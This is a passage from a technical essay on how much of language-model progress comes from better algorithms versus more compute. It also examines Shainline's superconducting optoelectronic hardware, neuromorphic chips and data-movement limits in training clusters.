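The error has a floor, E, of 1.69 because text is partly unpredictable. Ten times the compute removes about 30% of the error above the floor. Halving that error takes about 90 times the compute (2^6.5).

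An improvement in code can have the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, or, if its benefit depends on scale, it can make the error fall faster as compute grows.

### A 22,000-fold gain in the historical record

Ho and colleagues fitted their scaling law, which accounts for yearly progress, to published results on two old text datasets, WikiText and the Penn Treebank. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, their estimates imply that better methods improved performance as much as using about 22,000 times more compute would have.

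Together with the million-fold growth in training compute, this amounts to a factor of 22 billion. On a logarithmic scale, code contributed 42% of this and compute 58%. Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide the fall in prediction error between particular pairs of models, which gave code a smaller share:

| From | To | More compute | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
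| Recurrent network, 2012 | Transformer, 2018 | 67% | 33% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM, 2016 | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |

Algorithms account for a smaller share of progress in the later pairs of models. Ho and colleagues found no slowdown in algorithmic progress after 2018, so they think the share most likely fell because developers began to spend much more on compute.

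In these comparisons, nearly all the improvement attributed to algorithms comes from better use of data, and very little from better use of parameters. Erdil and Besiroglu found roughly the opposite in image recognition, but the difference may be smaller than it looks, because the language model study counts cleaner text as better use of data.

The figure of 22,000 is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues note that no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000, and they would not expect one, because early researchers never trained old kinds of network with the enormous compute it would require. They also warn that some methods may help only at large scale, so their result doesn't mean that modern methods would let a tiny model match a huge one. Whitfill (2025), whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, argues that the estimate may be about ten times too high because newer methods and larger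 budgets tend to appear in the same models.

### Looking for the gain in experiments

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the gain by training old and new kinds of networks. They started with the LSTM, which reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary in a fixed-length list of numbers. A transformer instead uses attention to compare each token directly with the earlier ones.

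At the smallest scale, all their changes together, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, saved only a factor of 7.9. They then added estimates from other studies for three changes they had not tested. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, might save a factor of 2, better data a factor of 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens a factor of 1.6. The four factors multiply to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

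The team next asked whether the gain would grow with scale. They trained LSTMs and two kinds of transformer in many sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. One kind of transformer was modern, and the other used older choices for four components. All the networks learned from the same web text, and the team tuned each kind in the same way. For each one they fitted a curve in which the error above a floor of 1.9 falls as a power of compute:

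| Network | Exponent | Cut in error from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14% |
| Transformer with older components | 0.089 | 19% |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 19% |

The newer components hardly changed the exponent, so they save roughly the same proportion of compute at any scale. The transformer itself changed the exponent a great deal, so its savings grow with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to bring the error down to 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5 above the floor.

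### Gains that grow with compute

The exponents imply that when a modern transformer gets ten times more compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times more, to keep up. The compute-equivalent gain therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute, even though the code of both networks stays the same.

By this reasoning, the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. Ho and colleagues had estimated it at only 7.2-fold, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7, but their formula assumed that every transformer cuts the error by the same proportion. That assumption leaves little room for the advantage to grow with scale, and their estimate rises only from 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵.

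The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between the size of a model and its training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues showed two years later that size and data should grow at about the same rate. For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues give for the two rules lead to very different models:

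| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens | Error above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, 2020 | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.53 |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 5.8 billion | 373 billion | 0.43 |

Reaching 0.43 with Kaplan's division of the budget would take far more compute. To reach 0.53, a developer who follows the newer rule needs only 1/3.7 as much compute as one who follows Kaplan's. By the same formulas, the saving grows from a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP to about 18 at 10²⁴. Kaplan's team went wrong partly because they worked with small models. The mistake wasted little compute at that scale, so a researcher with a small budget would have had trouble noticing it.

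Gundlach and colleagues extended all these trends to the budgets of 2023:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Newer components and mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 in the historical study. Better data, many small improvements that the team did not test, or an error in the extrapolation could explain some of the difference.

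A laboratory limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP per training run would have gained more from better chips than from better code over the decade. Even with access to the same papers and code as laboratories with more compute, its total gain from algorithms would have been about 20-fold, compared with 32-fold from Moore's law.

Growth of this kind can also mislead forecasters. If a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year and increases only the compute, at the historical rate of about fourfold a year, the model's efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Someone who saw only the LSTM comparison would conclude that researchers were making steady discoveries, when the developer had only bought more compute. The apparent progress in code would stop if the developer stopped increasing compute.

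### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

These experiments were tiny by the standards of the field. The final ones took three days on eight V100 GPUs. The largest transformer used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, so the estimate for 2023 applies to about 65,000 times more compute than the team used to train any model.

Over such a distance, a small error in the exponents has a large effect. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and the transformer by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so that conclusion is more reliable than the total. Tadepalli uses an earlier version of the study, which had a total of 6,930, about twice the current one.

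The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years learning how to enlarge transformers but have published little on enlarging LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. As a precedent, Gundlach and colleagues cite SGD, a simple training method that researchers long believed was much worse for transformers than the popular Adam, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap. But the team trained on passages of only 128 tokens. Transformers probably benefit more than LSTMs from long passages, so using short ones may have hidden part of their advantage.

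The historical record can't resolve this question. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their formula with exponents that changed over time, and these predicted held-out results about as well as the version with fixed exponents. It is also unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, so the factor of 3.7 is a calculation of what could have happened.

Even so, the direct measurements, 7.9 and 29, don't depend on extrapolation to 2023, and the gap clearly widened within the range tested. This is good evidence that one number can't describe how much code has improved.

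### Later estimates of yearly progress

Newer studies give a wide range of rates for progress from better code. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, cites an estimate of about sixfold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists other estimates of up to tenfold a year.

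| What becomes cheaper | Gain per year | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Training to predict text, at a fixed 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.3 | Calculated from Gundlach and colleagues |
| Training to predict text, as budgets grew | 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Training to predict text, historical fit | about 3 | Ho and colleagues |
| Running an open model at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2 | Tadepalli |
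| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Training to a fixed level across many benchmarks | about 6 | Genewein and colleagues |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10 | Cunningham and colleagues |

The three lowest rates cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and stop in 2023. The higher ones also count what developers do afterwards, such as teaching a model to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times more pretraining compute. A single jump of that size greatly raises the average over a short period. These rates also leave out the extra compute needed to run a model that reasons for longer.

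The recent figures also rest on weaker data. Cunningham and colleagues say that estimates of training compute for models since 2024 are uncertain, so nobody can be sure how much of a new model's improvement came from more compute.

The price of running a model that reaches a fixed score has fallen faster still, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. Better code explains only part of this, because chips became cheaper and suppliers competed. Developers also spend more on training small models so that they are cheap to run, which moves the cost from running to training.

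Genewein and colleagues attribute algorithmic progress largely to many small changes that add up, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of it to two large changes. The evidence for pretraining up to 2023 favors the second view, because the small changes saved little compute when Gundlach's team tested them, and even less in combination. That view may not hold for the later stages of training, where nobody has published comparable experiments.

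### Better chips, more chips and longer runs

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of this growth to the amount of computing a dollar buys, which has grown about 1.5-fold a year, and to spending on hardware, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Only the first is hardware progress as defined here.

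Over ten years, growth of 1.5 times a year compounds to a factor of about 58, and growth of 2.5 times a year to about 9,500. Their product is 550,000, a little over half of the million-fold growth in training compute. The remaining factor of about 1.8 could come from longer runs, or from using a larger share of a company's chips for one run, since a single model has used only a small part of the total. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest.

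The world's stock of AI computing power is growing about 3.3 times a year, through both better chips and more of them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010. If both rates still hold, individual training runs are using a larger share of the stock each year or lasting longer, and neither trend can continue indefinitely.

The shares of code, spending and better chips depend on which rate of algorithmic progress is right. The table divides the yearly growth on a logarithmic scale and leaves out longer runs:

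| Yearly gain from code | Code | Spending on hardware | Better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 36% | 44% | 20% |
| 3 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| 6 | 58% | 29% | 13% |
| 10 | 64% | 25% | 11% |

Better chips have the smallest share in every row. This somewhat understates their importance, because a developer can use far more chips for one model only if data moves between them quickly enough. But most of the growth has come from better code and from buying more of the existing kind of machine.

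Estimates based on what models can do give similar shares for code. Tadepalli cites one in which software accounts for 46% of the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, with a range of 31% to 71%. In another, software accounts for 52% of the growth in a combined index of benchmark scores.

### Progress on a fixed set of chips

If most gains from code appear only as compute grows, progress should be slow when the hardware stays the same. The NanoGPT speedrun is a useful check on this. Programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed error in the least time on fixed chips, much as others do with CIFAR-10.

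Cunningham and colleagues state that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is an improvement of about 2.5 times a year, well above the 1.3 times a year that Gundlach's results imply for a small fixed budget.

The two rates measure different things, however. Training time also falls when programmers use a chip more fully. FlashAttention, for example, saves time by reorganising how a transformer's attention uses memory, without reducing the number of operations. Faster chips shorten training too, so code accounts for the whole factor of 700 only if the earlier and later runs used the same machines. GPT-2 was also larger than any network that Gundlach and colleagues trained, and transformers already had a substantial lead at its scale.

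The records do show that people keep finding improvements when they have a reason to work on small models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, interviewed contributors to the speedrun and estimated that each 1% of extra speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. At that rate, doubling the speed would cost about $175,000. METR also tested AI agents, which found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars. That result comes from a single run, but it is consistent with the earlier contest, in which agents used thousands of GPU-hours for a small improvement.

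### Whether researchers found what they were looking for

Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithms have helped large training runs most, and use two simple formulas to show why it matters. Let A stand for the quality of the algorithms, T for training compute and C for the capability that results. Forecasters usually assume:

C = A × T

With T fixed at 10, raising A from 10 to 1,000 raises capability from 100 to 10,000. An extreme alternative is:

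C = min(A, T) × T

Under the second formula, the same improvement in algorithms leaves capability at 10 × 10 = 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better methods. If that formula were close to the truth, an AI system that improved its own code on a fixed set of machines would soon stop getting better.

Another explanation they offer is that researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because their compute was growing. A laboratory whose budget grows fourfold each year has little reason to look for methods that work best on a small budget. If compute stopped growing, researchers would look for different methods, and progress might continue. Academic groups with small budgets already look for such methods to some extent.

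Earlier cases give this some support. Christiano noted that programmers stop improving chess engines for small computers once nobody uses those computers. In image recognition, where some researchers did aim for efficiency, the compute requirement fell 44-fold. The speed records for small language models also support it, with the reservations already given.

There is also evidence against the idea that these methods save little compute in small models because researchers chose them for large ones. Gundlach and colleagues worked at scales only slightly below those at which researchers first explored many of the methods, and the inventors could not have tried them in enormous training runs. Small budgets were normal for years, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that worked well on small budgets, yet the methods they found still reduced the compute needed for small models by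 less than a factor of 10.

The reply shows that the past pattern need not continue, but it doesn't show that large gains at a fixed scale exist. Compute and research effort grew together, so we can't separate the two explanations using past results. A fair test would give good researchers a fixed compute budget for several years and reward them only for results achieved within it. The speedrun comes closest to this, but its participants can use methods that large laboratories developed with far more compute.

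### Breadth on conventional chips

Lower error in predicting text does not by itself mean greater breadth, so the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, is more relevant to the claim. Cunningham and colleagues find that the index rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and that this rate has stayed nearly constant over many orders of magnitude. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

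The slope probably overstates the effect of compute, because larger models also tend to be newer and to have better code. This hardly matters for the hardware argument, because the gains were made on conventional machines whether they came from code or from more chips. The argument implies that models run on such machines should gain little breadth, but they have gained a lot on the available tests.

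The transformer is also relevant to the argument about information integration, because attention combines information from all the earlier tokens in a passage. Error fell faster with compute in the networks that used attention. Gundlach and colleagues did not isolate attention as the cause, but the result suggests that integrating information more widely can be a large advantage, and that programmers can achieve this integration in software on ordinary chips.

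Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI systems could become much better at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as making a training program faster, without improving as much at less well-defined work. Data may limit these broader abilities. They quote Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, which agrees with Ng's account of how developers extend a model to one domain after another. Gundlach and colleagues describe a large comparison in which the researchers claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency for their own carefully filtered collection of web text, while most older collections were within a factor of three of each other.

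Part of the claim about hardware still holds in a weaker form. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, language models have needed rapidly growing amounts of compute, both to improve directly and to benefit from better code. A shortage of chips, electricity or money could therefore slow both kinds of progress. More devices of the current kind would relieve that shortage, and nothing in the history of language models so far shows that the devices have to become more complex.

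## Hardware proposed for general intelligence

Language models have advanced a lot on conventional chips, but some engineers argue that these chips are the wrong hardware for general intelligence. Shainline argues this in detail in *Optoelectronic Intelligence*. He defines general intelligence as the ability to take in many kinds of knowledge and form one coherent picture of the world. In his account, the brain does this by combining the work of many specialised processors, from single synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) to whole brain regions. A machine would therefore need processors that perform complex local computations, and communication fast enough to combine their results across the whole system.

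### Short paths and shared wires

Pooling is slow if a signal has to pass through many neurons on its way. Shainline therefore considers the average path length, which is the number of connections on the shortest route between two neurons, averaged over all pairs. Suppose a network has N neurons with k random connections each. One step from any neuron reaches k others, two steps reach about k², and L steps reach about k^L. Setting k^L equal to N gives:

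L ≈ ln N / ln k

A network of a million neurons with 1,000 connections each has a path length of ln 10⁶ / ln 10³ = 2. So does a network of a hundred million neurons with 10,000 connections each. The second network is about the size of the human hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory.

This approximation slightly underestimates the path length. *Considerations for neuromorphic supercomputing in semiconducting and superconducting optoelectronic hardware* (Primavera and Shainline, 2021) uses a fuller formula, equivalent to L = (ln N − 0.577) / ln k + 1/2, which gives about 2.4 for both networks. By that formula, a path length of exactly 2 requires nearly 7,000 connections per neuron in the smaller network and nearly 150,000 in the larger one. *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic* (Shainline, 2018) gave a figure of only a little over 1,000 for a million neurons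 because it put the 1/2 in a different place in the formula.

The target path length matters more than the formula. A network of a million neurons needs only about 200 connections per neuron for a path length of 3. Shainline wants shorter paths because the hippocampus seems to have them and recalls memories quickly. That is a reasonable guide for an engineer, but it doesn't show that intelligence fails at a path length of 3 or 4.

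Ordinary transistors have trouble making even 200 direct connections. A transistor has to charge every wire it drives, so in practice it drives around ten others. To get around this, engineers give each neuron an address and send its signals as messages over shared wires. When several neurons need the same wire, their messages queue. As the network grows, its neurons have to fire less often to keep the queues short. Shainline cites a design study that fits 250 million electrical neurons on one wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. With 1,000 connections each, they could fire only 10 times a second.

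Light avoids the queue because one pulse can split among thousands of waveguides, tiny channels that carry light across a chip. Each neuron can have its own permanent route to every neuron it signals, so the remaining delay is mostly travel time. In the 2018 paper, Shainline uses this delay to calculate how large the system can be. If a signal must cross the system within one cycle of the rhythm that coordinates the system, the maximum width is the signal's speed divided by the rhythm's frequency. Light in glass travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a system running at 20 million cycles a second could be 10 metres wide, and one running at a million could fill a data centre.

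### What a synapse and a neuron must do

Light is much less useful for computing, because pulses pass through each other and are hard to store. Shainline proposes computing with superconducting circuits instead, which carry current without resistance when cooled to about 4 kelvin (−269 °C). His argument for them depends on device complexity, because each synapse has to do far more than a transistor does.

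A signal starts when a photon strikes a thin superconducting wire in the synapse and briefly makes it resistive. The wire's current then diverts into a Josephson junction, a very fast superconducting switch, which emits a train of identical magnetic pulses. These pulses add current to a loop. A separate bias current controls how many pulses each photon triggers, and so acts as the synapse's weight. Other junctions combine the currents from many loops. If the total passes a threshold, an amplifier drives a light-emitting diode (LED), which sends a flash to all the neuron's targets.

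The current in the loop leaks away through a resistor, falling in proportion to e^(−t/τ), where t is the time since the photon arrived and τ is a constant the designer chooses. Khan, Primavera and colleagues (2022), in *Demonstration of Superconducting Optoelectronic Single-Photon Synapses*, built synapses with τ from 271 nanoseconds to 5.83 milliseconds. One microsecond after a photon arrives, the fastest synapse would keep 2.5% of its current and the slowest 99.98%. The slowest can therefore count photons over a much longer period, while the fastest responds almost only to photons that have just arrived.

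Shainline also wants each synapse to learn by changing its own weight according to when the neurons on either side fire. A GPU can do all of this too, but only by fetching stored numbers, updating them and writing them back. In his design, the physical behaviour of the circuit performs these functions.

### What his group has built

In 2020 Shainline wrote that his group at the National Institute of Standards and Technology had demonstrated all the core components separately. The optical link, which joined a silicon LED to a detector on the same chip, was the weakest. Its efficiency was 5 × 10⁻⁷, and large systems would ideally have an efficiency of 10⁻³, 2,000 times higher.

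| Component | What the group showed | What a large system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Light link | Efficiency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ |
| Amplifier for the LED | 10,000 flashes a second, with the LED on a separate chip | 20 million a second, on one chip |
| Waveguides | 10 inputs joined to 100 outputs | Thousands of connections for each neuron |
| Synapse, 2022 | Detector and Josephson junctions on one chip | The same, hundreds of times smaller |
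| Stored weights, 2023 | About 415 levels | 16 to 256 levels |

Khan and colleagues' synapse was the first device to combine these detectors and junctions on one chip. Each signal used 33 attojoules (33 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules), or about a thousand times more with cooling included. But the team lit the whole chip with an outside laser and set each weight with a current from outside the refrigerator. A large network could not have a separate wire for every weight.

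In *Programmable Superconducting Optoelectronic Single-Photon Synapses with Integrated Multi-State Memory* (2023), Primavera, Khan and colleagues solved the second problem by storing the weight as a current circulating in another superconducting loop. Their most precise device had an estimated 415 levels. They inferred this number from how the response rose and levelled off, because the steps between neighbouring weights were too small to distinguish from measurement noise. A simpler version held its weight for 48 hours with no visible drift. All weights are lost if the chip warms above about 9 kelvin, so a power failure could erase them unless a copy had been saved elsewhere.

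This device still received its light from a laser, and the team left a complete neuron with its own light source to future work. As of January 2025, according to the *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025), nobody had combined semiconductors, superconductors and light circuits on one chip in a way that used the strengths of all three.

### The size and power of a brain-scale machine

Shainline also estimates how many optical neurons would fit on a wafer. Waveguides take up most of the space, and his formula is:

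N = 2√2 · r² · (p / (w · k))²

Here r is the wafer's radius, p the number of waveguide layers, w the spacing between waveguides, and k the number of connections per neuron. With a radius of 150 millimetres, six layers, a spacing of 1.5 micrometres and 1,000 connections per neuron, the formula gives about a million neurons per wafer. A machine with the 10 billion neurons of the human cerebral cortex would need 10,000 such wafers.

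Because k is squared, a wafer has room for only a hundredth as many neurons if each has ten times as many connections. At 10,000 connections per neuron, a wafer holds about 10,000 neurons. The network of 100 million neurons from the path-length example would then need about 10,000 wafers, as many as Shainline allows for the whole cortex. More layers would help, since p is squared too, but dense connections take up a lot of space even with light.

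He assumes that the light sources turn one part in 10,000 of their energy into light. Each wafer would then use one watt, and 10,000 wafers would use 10 kilowatts. Cooling multiplies this by about a thousand, to 10 megawatts, roughly the power of a large supercomputer. The network would run at up to 30,000 times the speed of the brain. Primavera and Shainline put the efficiency of one kind of silicon LED for this purpose at about one part in a million. At that efficiency, the same machine would need about a gigawatt, the output of a large power station.

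Primavera and Shainline's comparison with a room-temperature design also weakens the case for superconductors. A superconducting detector needs about 7 photons, or 0.9 attojoules, to register a signal reliably. Cooling multiplies that energy by a thousand, to 0.9 femtojoules. An ordinary light detector needs about 5,000 photons, or 0.7 femtojoules, and no such cooling, so the two use about the same energy. The superconducting design can still use far dimmer light sources, which are easier to make. They concluded that no technology, superconducting or room-temperature, was ready to support a network on the scale of the brain.

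### Great Sky's claims

Shainline has since left the institute to run Great Sky, a company he founded with three former colleagues to sell this hardware. It launched in March 2026 with $14 million of investment and plans to deliver chips later that year, according to *AI bubble driving interest in chip alternatives* (Jones, 2026). Great Sky said in its launch announcement it had integrated its components into complete neural networks.

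Shainline (2026), in *Superconductors and Light Will Transform AI*, reports that the company completed the designs of three wafers in a year and sent them for manufacture. By his account, the first classified up to 10 million small images a second, the second classified more than a million spoken words a minute, and the third is a reprogrammable chip with 1,008 adjustable parameters. These are the company's own results. He gives no new figure for the efficiency of the light sources.

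The claims about cost are projections from much smaller devices. Great Sky's *Intelligence requires its own hardware* lists a price of $0.01 per million tokens of language-model text, against $3 on today's best hardware. Shainline also projects that a system with a trillion parameters would cost about $30 million. Such a system would have a billion times as many parameters as the reprogrammable chip. Even the Tiny Recursive Model, which solved grid puzzles but could not hold a conversation, had 7 million parameters.

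Shainline now expects 40 billion parameters on a wafer, which is hard to reconcile with the group's earlier work. Primavera and Shainline had estimated that a synapse would measure about 30 micrometres on each side, with little reason to shrink it further. One layer of a wafer has room for about 79 million synapses of that size, so 40 billion would need around 500 layers, while their 2021 plan had eight. Either the new synapses are far smaller, or several parameters share one circuit.

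The company's energy figures raise a similar question. It claims a speed of 60 million video frames a second and an energy use of 192 joules for a ten-minute video. At 30 frames a second, such a video has 18,000 frames, which would take 0.3 milliseconds to process, so the machine would draw 640 kilowatts. Shainline told Jones that customers could use less power than a house, so that claim and the video figures presumably describe machines of very different sizes.

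### Brain-inspired machines made from ordinary transistors

Other engineers have built much larger neuromorphic (brain-inspired) systems without light or superconductors. Most use spiking neurons, which send brief pulses only when their input passes a threshold, so idle parts of the network use little power. James (2020), in *The Why, What and How of Artificial General Intelligence Chip Development*, lists about a dozen such designs from the first generations, including IBM's TrueNorth, Intel's Loihi and the University of Manchester's SpiNNaker. Some of the largest systems are:

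| System | Neurons | Connections per neuron | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth, one chip, 2014 | 1 million | 256 | Under 0.1 watts |
| SpiNNaker, 2018 | Up to 1 billion | About 1,000, by design | About 100 kilowatts |
| Intel's Hala Point, 2024 | 1.15 billion | About 110 | Up to 2.6 kilowatts |
| Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey, 2025 | Over 2 billion | About 50 | About 2 kilowatts |
| Human brain | 86 billion | Thousands | 20 watts |

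The machines' numbers are capacities their developers announced, and a real program may use much less. The numbers partly support Shainline's point about wiring. Hala Point and Darwin Monkey have a thousand times as many neurons as a TrueNorth chip but fewer connections per neuron. If those connections were random, the fuller formula would give path lengths of about 5 and 6. A random network of 10 billion neurons with 10,000 connections each would have a path length of about 3.

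SpiNNaker shows that shared wires can carry denser connections if the neurons fire slowly enough. It uses a million simple processor cores that exchange short messages, and its designers planned for neurons that fire about 10 times a second, like many neurons in the brain. So the shared wiring limits speed more than connectivity, which agrees with the wafer study that Shainline cites.

None of these machines has shown anything like the breadth of a large language model running on GPUs. Zhejiang University says Darwin Monkey can run a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but the model's abilities came from training, not from the brain-like chips. Billions of artificial neurons in hardware have not been enough to achieve that breadth. Shainline could answer that the neurons were too simple and too sparsely connected, but he accepts that better hardware won't produce general intelligence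 without new theory about how to organise and train it.

### Simulating the same network on a GPU

A digital computer can simulate Shainline's circuits because their currents follow known equations, which a program can solve to any useful precision. His own group runs such simulations. Primavera and colleagues describe a simulator for the hardware and a simulated network that used their synapse design and learned to classify simple images. If a network of these devices were generally intelligent, an accurate simulation with enough memory and time would give the same answers.

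Great Sky maintains that it "isn't enough to digitally emulate what neurons and synapses do". But the reasons its founders and others give for new hardware are mostly about efficiency. According to a research proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, poorly matched hardware causes problems of time and energy. James argues that software alone cannot make a general system compact and efficient enough for uses such as controlling a robot that plays football. These are serious reasons, but they concern what is practical to run, not what a conventional computer can compute.

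By a rough calculation, a few hundred of Nvidia's H100 GPUs might run a simple version of a network of 10 billion neurons at the speed of the brain. If each neuron has 1,000 connections, the network has 10¹³ weights, which at one byte each would fill the memory of about 125 GPUs. If every neuron fires 10 times a second, the simulation would read 10¹⁴ weights a second, which 30 GPUs could do in principle.

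Simulating a brain is much harder in practice, because the chips also have to track every neuron and exchange signals. In 2024 a group led from Fudan University in Shanghai described a simulation of 86 billion neurons on 14,012 GPUs. The hardware could run a simulation of that size, but far more slowly than a living brain.

Shainline's argument is much stronger for a simulation that runs at 30,000 times the speed of the brain. An event that takes a millisecond in the brain would have to take 33 nanoseconds in the simulation. A message between chips in an ordinary cluster takes microseconds, so the simulation would fall behind no matter how many chips it used. D. E. Shaw Research built Anton to overcome the same obstacle in simulating proteins. Running a brain-scale network that fast would require new hardware. But the human brain works without such speed, and nobody has shown that general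 intelligence needs it.

Software also provides the dense connections that Shainline wants. Each unit in the widest layers of OpenAI's GPT-3 takes input from 12,288 others, more than most neurons in his examples do. The GPU makes these connections one after another by reading weights from memory, so they don't need separate wires.

### Moving data inside training clusters

The time conventional machines spend reading memory is the best evidence from them that Shainline has identified a real problem. A chip must fetch each weight from memory before using it, and memory is slow compared with arithmetic. When a language model writes for one user, the chip reads every weight to produce each token. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Two H100s together can read 6.7 terabytes a second, so they can produce at most 48 tokens a second for that user, and their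 arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

Developers reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so that each weight does more work every time the chip reads it. Training allows even more reuse, because the model processes millions of tokens in one step. But large models don't fit on one chip, so the chips must keep exchanging intermediate results and corrections to the weights. Nvidia's published specifications show how the links have developed:

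| Chip | Arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | Memory (terabytes a second) | Links to nearby chips (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 2017 | 125 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| H100, 2022 | 989 | 3.35 | 0.9 |
| B200, 2024 | 2,250 | 8 | 1.8 |

Between the V100 and the B200, 16-bit arithmetic became 18 times faster, memory 9 times faster, and the links between nearby chips 6 times faster. In the latest step, memory roughly kept pace with arithmetic, but the links did not. Connections between more distant chips are slower still. An H100 can typically send data across the wider cluster at about a ninth of the speed possible within its own group.

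Meta reported that the 16,384 H100s that trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 achieved about 40% of their peak speed. Data movement explains only part of the loss, since chips also wait for each other and do work that their fastest circuits can't speed up. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimated that, in a three-month run, data movement would make chips spend much more time waiting once training passed about 10²⁸ FLOP, and that 10³¹ FLOP would be infeasible with current methods and hardware. At recent growth rates in training compute, developers would reach the lower figure within a few years. The study also found that wider models with fewer layers, or larger batches of training data, could raise both limits.

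The brain has a similar problem. *The hardware is the software* (Laydevant, Wright and colleagues, 2023) cites a study estimating that communication uses about 35 times as much energy as computation in the human cortex. Better connections are therefore likely to help almost any large system, whatever its processors are made of.

Chip companies can use light for communication without adopting the rest of Shainline's design. Data centres already use optical fibre between racks, and Google connects groups of its TPUs through switches that redirect beams of light with tiny mirrors. Nvidia has announced switches with optical parts placed next to the electronic chip. These machines still compute with transistors. They reduce the communication bottleneck where it limits developers most, without giving each artificial neuron its own light source. This hardware progress doesn't require the processors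 themselves to become more like neurons.

### Whether existing chips decide which ideas succeed

The success of language models on GPUs might be a poor test of other hardware. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. For example, researchers had worked out most of the basic methods for neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the networks became practical only after GPUs, which companies had developed for video games, sped up the calculations. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network with a billion connections. A year later, researchers trained one of the same size on three machines with GPUs.

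The transformer may have benefited in the same way. Unlike an LSTM, it can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which suits a GPU. Gundlach and colleagues measured the transformer's advantage in operations instead of time, so it doesn't simply reflect faster processing. But that speed is probably one reason developers have worked much more on transformers than on LSTMs or spiking networks.

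Hooker's argument gives investors and governments a reason to fund unusual hardware, because nobody can judge an idea fairly on machines that suit competing ideas. The argument doesn't show that the neglected ideas would have done better. It also applies to Shainline's design, which fixes most of the connections when the chip is made. Research that needed a different pattern of connections would be at a disadvantage on his machines, much as spiking networks are on GPUs.

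Laydevant and colleagues raise a separate objection to brain-like hardware in general. The brain's design suits its own physics, in which signals travel slowly along fibres and pass between cells as chemicals. Copying that design into a material with different physics can lose the advantage. They cite the silicon retina, an early light sensor, as a case where copying worked. Human eyes respond to the logarithm of brightness, and transistors do this naturally, so engineers could copy this response with little effort. Many later projects used devices that did not naturally behave like idealised neurons, so imitating them took complicated circuits and wasted energy.

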